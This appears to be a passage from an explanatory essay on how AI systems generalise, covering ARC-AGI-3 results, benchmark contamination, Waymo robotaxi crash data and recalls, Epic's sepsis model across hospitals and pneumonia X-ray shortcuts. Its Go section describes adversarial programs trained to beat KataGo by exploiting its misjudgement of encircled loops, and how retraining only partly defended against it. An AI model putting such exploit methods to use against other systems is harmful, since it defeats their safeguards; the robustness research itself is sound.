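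Astra didn't need to search this way. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. It kept notes on object positions, the rules it had inferred and its next moves, in a shorthand it made up as it played. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games, but it now observes that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

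### Practice on similar puzzles

Memory settings can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's earlier jump to stronger logical reasoning. The model solved five public games that no other model had completed, and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

Another possibility is that developers trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The company could have collected examples of good and bad play in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring such puzzles well. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it trained Opus 5 this way.

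Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games belonging to the independent researcher Guanghan Ning, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated failure, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. He wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the gain was. That seems right, since either a narrow skill or bad luck could explain a poor result on a single odd game.

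Results for other models show that skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. The scoring rules differ, so the percentages don't measure the same thing. But a model with a general ability to work out hidden rules should presumably have got further in the games. Perhaps these models lacked practice at exploring, or the harness left them without a usable memory.

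The efficiency score can't settle the matter either, because it counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the games it played in training. Chollet's original proposal requires counting both, since someone who has already solved a thousand puzzle games will need fewer moves in the next one. The human testers had past experience too, probably including plenty of video games. If developers did train on thousands of invented games, the scores would still be evidence of real generalisation to private games with different mechanics, but much weaker evidence that a model could handle a task unlike any game.

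### Problems without a published answer

Unsolved problems are new in a different way, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any single line never disconnects two points. It is that every such network contains a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice.

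The same model scored 7.8% on games that many members of the public can finish in minutes. A problem can therefore be new because nobody knows the answer, even though the definitions, related theorems and methods of proof are all in the training data. In the games, an answer is easy to recognise once found, but the player first has to work out what the problem is. This fits Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models learn methods from documents and apply them to new questions.

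The ARC Prize Foundation offers a more specific explanation, arguing that reasoning models can automate work where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics often meets both conditions. A proof checker, for example, can reject bad proofs during training, which generates a great deal of relevant experience without anyone writing it down. The foundation also holds that human reasoning depends much less on knowledge of the subject. That is rather too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but the two conditions help explain why success is so uneven.

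Research has no automatic checker when part of the job is deciding which experiment would answer the question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which AI agents worked on research questions whose results had not been published. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results. Training data contains many examples of writing and running code, and programs can test much of that work automatically. Judging whether a result answers an open question is harder to check. The study covers only two cases, so it gives an example of where agents can fail but doesn't establish how often they do.

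### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Chollet's argument applies especially well to the board game Go, where a program can play itself millions of times. KataGo, a freely available program, became far stronger than any human player largely in this way. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

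The attacker won by letting KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a large loop. The attacker then gradually surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo rated the loop as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all the stones in it. Strong players rarely let such a position develop, so games between copies of a strong program presumably contain few examples. An expert who studied the attacker's games learned to beat top programs the same way, without help from a computer.

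Looking further ahead only partly protected KataGo. When the researchers let it examine ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the attacker still won 72% of the time. KataGo uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches when looking ahead, and that network misjudged the loops. Its parameters also stay fixed while it plays, and it keeps no memory of earlier games, so the same attack kept working.

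KataGo's developers later added positions with such loops to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence. They also tested training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers and using a different kind of network. The defences could stop known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on loop positions, 81% against the one trained on successive attackers and 78% against the new network. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the loop.

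Retraining KataGo's network on relevant examples corrected its errors in the positions most like those examples, but did not teach it a reliable general rule about loops. Zhou and colleagues' small network could use a rare character correctly after a single example, but only because its design matched the way the parts combined. Nobody has shown that the design of KataGo's network suits judging loops as well.

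The attackers' win rates exaggerate how often KataGo would fail in unfamiliar positions generally, because the attackers played a huge number of games against it to find its weaknesses. An ordinary opponent who plays oddly would usually lose. The average case matters more for a system with no hostile opponent. But the experiments show that a system with superhuman skill, even after millions of games, can still make a mistake that a competent amateur would avoid.

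### What outsiders cannot check

A private test prevents a model from memorising the exact questions, as long as they stay private. The semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of this, so it keeps a second set for its own competition.

A test kept secret can still contain problems that follow familiar templates. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine two models, one that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of a certain type and one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem step by step, while the second may recognise a routine. Both can give the right answer, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Semantic duplicates, like those in Olmo 3's training data, are a more extreme case.

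In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that rising scores shouldn't be treated as evidence of general ability, because test questions may have appeared in the training data, a problem known as contamination. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to do unless the question was in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith also believe that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. Few AI researchers would agree, but the narrower point that outsiders can rarely rule out contamination doesn't depend on that belief. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this point doesn't make every high score false.

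The effect of unfamiliar test material on a model's score is hard to measure. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. The newer test included private code that the models were unlikely to have seen, but its designers also made the tasks longer and harder. Without comparable tasks that differ only in familiarity, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from unfamiliar code.

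The ARC-AGI-3 games have a similar limit. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games leave out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, so it doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

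## Driverless taxis: many miles and unfamiliar road situations

Public roads are far more open-ended than the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best-documented AI system operating on public roads is Waymo's driverless taxi service. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has carried the public in Phoenix since 2020. Its cars operate only in areas and conditions that the company has approved. American regulators require Waymo to report crashes and safety defects, so outsiders can examine its failures.

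The driverless miles that Waymo describes as experience are only a rough measure of what its software learned from. The count leaves out miles with a safety driver aboard, and developers choose which recordings to train on.

### Fewer crashes on city streets

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the average rate for human drivers in the same places. They were in about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected at the human rate. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

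Three crashes is a small number, and luck could have made it lower or higher. If the number of crashes follows the usual statistical model for rare events, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and the types of road in the original service, which excludes freeways. Because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, they weight each district by how much Waymo drives there. Finally, they increase the number of injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the number of serious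 crashes in this way, which probably makes that comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in older cars with fewer safety features. The 95% figure therefore compares Waymo with average driving in these places, and doesn't show that the software is twenty times as safe as a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but it has no good data on how many miles those drivers travel.

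The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports and kept only the crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

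This check is not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Still, a separate team with different rules for counting crashes also found a large reduction, so Waymo's choice of method can't fully explain the result.

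Results from newer cities support the argument for amount of experience. Waymo drove only 8.6 million of the miles in Atlanta, but its rate of injury crashes there was 0.81 per million miles, compared with 0.67 across all five areas and 6.44 for human drivers in Atlanta. The Atlanta rate is based on about seven crashes, but at close to the human rate there would have been more than fifty. Evidently, most of what the software needed for ordinary streets in Atlanta carried over from elsewhere. However, Waymo chose which cities to enter, and none of the five gets much snow.

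The record also seems to be improving as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the number per million miles is falling.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly made mistakes that most human drivers would easily avoid. The clearest evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file to notify the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of safety defects. Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road.

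The first of these recalls concerned school buses. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links this fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused Waymo's taxis to shut down, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A stationary car is less dangerous than one that passes a school bus, but a power cut affects many cars at once.

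On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car off the road. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy, and said by October that it had fixed the problem, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports.

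The most persistent failures happened on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned road works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

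Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The company made a change on 6 November to reduce their exposure to such lanes, but on 9 November three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The next day, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

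On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

The company filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers police hand signals. On 8 May, a car correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished installing the update for this fault on 6 November.

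| Recall | Filed | Cars | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flood water |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off while an officer's stop signal still applied |

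### Which miles are relevant

The 95% reduction and the freeway ban are consistent because the human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. A car that drives past workers at speed doesn't add to the crash statistics unless it hits someone.

The total mileage is also a poor measure of how prepared the cars were for closed lanes. Waymo first offered the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had allowed driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in 2024, but at first only with employees as passengers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Most of the 271.3 million miles must therefore come from ordinary streets. Waymo's mileage table divides the total by city and doesn't show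 how much was on freeways.

Only a small part of the cars' experience may be relevant to a given situation. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million of the miles were on freeways and that one freeway mile in 200 ran beside a closed lane. The cars would have driven 50,000 miles beside closed lanes, about 0.02% of the total. Another 100 million miles on city streets would not add to those 50,000, just as extra daytime images barely raise the effective sample size of a driving dataset with few night images.

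Even the 50,000 miles could overstate the fleet's experience with road works, because its cars may pass the same site hundreds of times in one night. In that case, the sample size for learning how closures vary is closer to the number of construction sites than to the number of miles, as with rooms in the robot experiments. Five cars failed on one night in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. If several of them met the same closure, their errors are not independent evidence of how often the software fails.

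Mileage is a misleading measure of failure for the same reason. Thirteen errors look negligible beside hundreds of millions of miles, but a regulator who wants to protect road workers needs to know how often the cars entered the closed lanes they encountered. Thirteen errors in 100,000 closures would be a low rate, though perhaps still an unacceptable one. If there were only 1,000 closures, the cars would have driven in among the workers at more than one in every hundred.

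### The arithmetic of rare situations

Closed lanes are at least a known hazard. A city also contains situations so rare that a large fleet may not have met them, such as a crane lowering a boat across a junction. Suppose that a particular situation occurs on average once every M miles, independently each time. The chance that a fleet has never met it after m miles is

(1 − 1/M)^m ≈ e^(−m/M)

If a hypothetical situation occurs once per 500 million miles, the chance that Waymo's cars never met it in their 271.3 million miles is e^(−0.543), or about 58%. Missing one such situation hardly matters because it will seldom come up, but there may be a great many of them.

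Suppose there are 1,000 different kinds, each equally rare, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Each kind has a 0.8% chance of turning up in a given week. Together they produce

1,000 × 4 million / 500 million = 8 encounters a week

At first, more than half of these encounters would be of a kind new to the fleet. The table shows how this share changes as the fleet drives more miles.

| Miles driven | Kinds never met | New kinds met in the next week |
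|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 581 | 4.6 |
| 543 million | 338 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 135 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 billion | 10 | 0.1 |

Doubling the distance driven removes over 40% of the gaps, and nearly all of them are gone after 2.3 billion miles. But at 4 million miles a week, reaching that total would take almost ten more years. A larger fleet would reach it sooner but would meet more unfamiliar situations each week until then.

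A driving system may need to meet a situation more than once to learn from it. In the Tsinghua robot experiments, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per room. If a driving system needed 50 encounters with each of these kinds of situation, the fleet would have to drive around 25 billion miles, which would take about 120 years at the same pace. Nobody knows how many encounters a driving system actually needs. Developers can also stage a situation on a test track or simulate it instead of waiting for it to happen by chance, but only if somebody has thought of it.

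A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet one of the 1,000 kinds of situation about once in 40 years, and would almost never meet the same kind twice. People still cope with most surprises on the road by using what they know about boats, cranes and other people. A driving system may also handle a new kind of situation by applying general rules it learned elsewhere, such as not hitting large objects. An estimate of how often a fleet will face something new is therefore not an estimate of how often it will fail.

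### Estimating how much is still new

Nobody can count the kinds of situation a fleet has never met. But a developer can estimate how often new ones will turn up, using only a record of the unusual events so far. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, to whom he credited the idea. It is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

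where N is the number of recorded events and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the record.

This works because an event picked at random from the record has an N₁/N chance of being the only one of its kind, which would make it new to the remaining events. If the next event comes from the same mix of situations, it has about the same chance of being new to the whole record.

The invented fleet shows that the estimate can be accurate. In 271.3 million miles, it would have about 543 encounters with the 1,000 rare kinds of situation. It would meet about 315 kinds once, 103 more than once, and 581 never. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 315/543, or 58%. The true chance is 581/1,000, also 58%, because all the kinds are equally common. A developer could calculate the estimate without knowing that there were 1,000 kinds.

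The percentage depends on which events the record includes. Suppose it also includes 100 kinds of more common events, such as a ball rolling into the road, and each kind occurs once per 5 million miles. These would add about 5,400 events but almost no kinds seen only once, so the estimate would fall to about 5%, although the fleet would face as many new situations as before. Dividing N₁ by the distance driven avoids this problem. With 315 kinds seen once in 271.3 million miles, the fleet should meet about 4.6 new kinds in its next 4 million miles, whether or not the record includes the common events.

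Applying this to a real fleet is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. If all closed lanes count as one kind, the fleet has seen it many times and the estimate of remaining novelty is low, but if each arrangement of cones, signs, lighting and police vehicles is a separate kind, almost every closure is new. Categories are useful when they require different responses or lead the software to make different errors, and developers may not discover these categories until something goes wrong.

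Clusters of events also distort the estimate. If seven cars meet the same strange closure in one night, that kind of situation is recorded seven times and does not count towards N₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once. Counting each closure once would correct this.

The estimate also assumes that future miles come from the same mix as past ones. A record from city streets would not have predicted how much was new on freeways, and a record from Phoenix would not predict how much would be new in a snowy city. Outsiders can't apply the method to Waymo anyway, because the federal reports omit unusual situations that didn't end in a crash.

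### Whether the situations were really unfamiliar

Calculations about rare events apply better to a boat hanging from a crane than to road works, which are common. In a letter to companies about driverless cars, NHTSA describes a clear pattern of the cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including by driving into active emergency scenes. The agency rejects the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" that companies can deal with later, according to CarPro's *NHTSA to driverless cars get out of the way*.

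The frequency of the incidents also makes it very unlikely that closed lanes as a category were missing from the software's experience by November. Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to 9 November. If the fleet was driving 4 million miles a week, that is about one incident per 2 million miles, counting all its driving, not only freeways. The cars must have met closed lanes at least that often, so closures are hundreds of times more common than the invented situations in the table. Closures vary, though, so this doesn't prove that each one looked familiar to the software.

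Waymo's recall report attributed the spring failures to the software failing to recognise construction zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. A failure of recognition could come from too few relevant examples. But a car might also detect the cones and still drive between them because its software treats a hazard in its own lane as more urgent. If the software learned its priorities, more examples in which the two hazards conflict might help, but freeway miles without such conflicts would not. If engineers set the priorities by hand, the engineers would have to change them.

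The school bus fault is even harder to blame on a lack of experience. Waymo's software already had features to stop a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. According to the recall report, this behaviour appeared only with that release. More miles beforehand would not necessarily have prevented the fault, but more testing on relevant examples, such as stopped school buses, might have caught it.

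The collision at the junction involved a different kind of error. The system lost relevant information it had already obtained during the task, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 harness that deleted a model's reasoning. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, but the software stopped applying the instruction once other vehicles hid the officer. Training could still be partly responsible, since a network might learn from examples to retain a signal after the officer disappears from view.

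Information that arrives during a task can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. After correctly stopping, it correctly asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, so the mistake was not unique to software.

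In San Antonio, the car detected the flood water but only slowed down. The recall report doesn't give a cause. The software may have lacked experience with deep water on fast roads, or it may have had a poor rule for acting on what it detected. In either case, better detection of water would not have been enough to fix the problem.

### Failures that returned after a fix

Waymo's record provides some evidence on whether adding relevant training examples is enough to fix a known failure. However, the company's updates changed several things at once, and the recall reports don't show how much of any fix was further training.

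In the earliest example, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo updated the software by the end of 2024. None of the five later recalls in the table concerns such barriers, which is weak evidence that the update worked.

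Stopped school buses proved more difficult. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025, but by 1 December the Austin school district had recorded another violation, the 20th that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the total reached 24 by mid-January.

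Waymo also sought relevant examples directly by working with the district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. A document from the Oregon Legislature quotes the organiser of one test session, who provided seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. He said that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. The session took place in a car park and may not have included the traffic, lighting and road layouts in which the cars went wrong.

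In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the original fix had been adequate, since most reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, but also parts of two school terms. The later work may well have succeeded where the first update did not, which would mean that the first update corrected one cause of the behaviour and left others, perhaps including remote assistants' mistakes.

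The freeway failures are the strongest evidence that a fix can fall short. The June update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority than other hazards, and make a car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more ways to help. These changes addressed both of the causes Waymo had named, but its cars still entered closed lanes eleven times in the autumn.

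Training KataGo on loop positions stopped the known attacks but not new variations on them. Waymo's new failures may likewise have involved closures unlike those in April and May. Tiền Phong reports that the autumn cases included lanes closed by patrol cars or construction vehicles as well as by cones. But a fleet that drives more freeway miles after an update also has more opportunities to fail, and Waymo began freeway service in Austin in September. Without a count of the closures its cars encountered, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update lowered the error rate, or by how much.

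Waymo also responded by keeping its cars out of situations they handled badly. After the flood, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might be under water. It has also taken driverless cars off freeways twice, while continuing to test there with a specialist behind the wheel. These measures bring the cars' use closer to their experience without adding training examples. They work only for hazards Waymo can predict. A map can show a planned closure or a road that often floods, but not where a police officer will start slowing traffic.

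## Medical prediction models moved to new hospitals

A hospital has to treat patients even when they differ from the people its prediction model learned from. Hundreds of American hospitals use models that a software company first developed on records from elsewhere. To check whether such a model still works, researchers run an external validation, which tests the model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training records. An internal validation tests it on patients who were left out of training but came from the same hospitals as the training records.

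Medical prediction models are usually scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if all of a model's risk estimates are twice as high as they should be.

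Many models are never tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis (a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail) and found that only 27 included external validation. Most of the high AUCs came from studies with internal validation.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built the model on about 405,000 hospital encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

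*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not been promptly given antibiotics by their doctors.

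Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the alert threshold. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but it would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

A better reason for caution is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The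 gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects both the move to a new hospital and the change in how performance was measured.

A model can look much more accurate just because of when its predictions are made. In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from every stage of a patient's stay, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Some of those predictions were made after staff had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. These orders go into the record that the model uses, so it can give a high score to a patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

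Results elsewhere were also poor on average, and they varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's training data included many patients but came from only three health systems, so its sample size for learning how hospitals differ was closer to three. Similarly, the number of rooms mattered more than the number of demonstrations in the robot experiments.

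### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can train further on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table shows the new version's results, with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

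| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same encounters, and the new version scored higher at every site. The new version did nearly as well, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

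Local training may not be the only reason for the better results, since Epic had also switched to a different kind of model and dealt with earlier criticisms of its methods. All four sites trained the new version on their own patients before using it, so we can't tell from the study how well it would have done without that step. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the model's scores that early.

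Even a model with a high AUC can give mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. Out of 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 have sepsis and 982 don't. An alert threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases, or about 11 patients, also flags about 39 (4%) of the patients without sepsis. Roughly four out of five alerts are therefore false, even though the model ranks patients very well.

### X-rays that give away their hospital

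The Epic studies show that performance varies between hospitals. An experiment with chest X-rays can show what a model has learned about the hospitals themselves, which the Epic studies can't. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on held-out patients from both places and on 3,807 images from Indiana University's network, which they never used to train the pneumonia models.

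| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test but 0.815 at Indiana. It also scored much lower when tested on either of its own hospitals alone. The combined score was higher because the labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could do well on the combined test just by working out where an image came from and giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score.

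How well would that work? About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other images did. If a program ranks images by hospital alone and ties count as half, then

AUC ≈ 0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind, which never looked at the lungs.

A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

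The researchers built five training sets to test whether the pneumonia networks used this cue. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
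| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better at familiar hospitals and apparently worse at Indiana. The gains are well beyond chance, but the losses are less certain because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia and each AUC there could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

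The hospital an image came from is a shortcut, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Zech and colleagues didn't vary the number of images, but more images from the same two hospitals, with the same disease rates, would have added evidence that the shortcut worked. When both hospitals had the same disease rate in the training set, the hospital no longer helped predict disease, and this change required no extra images.

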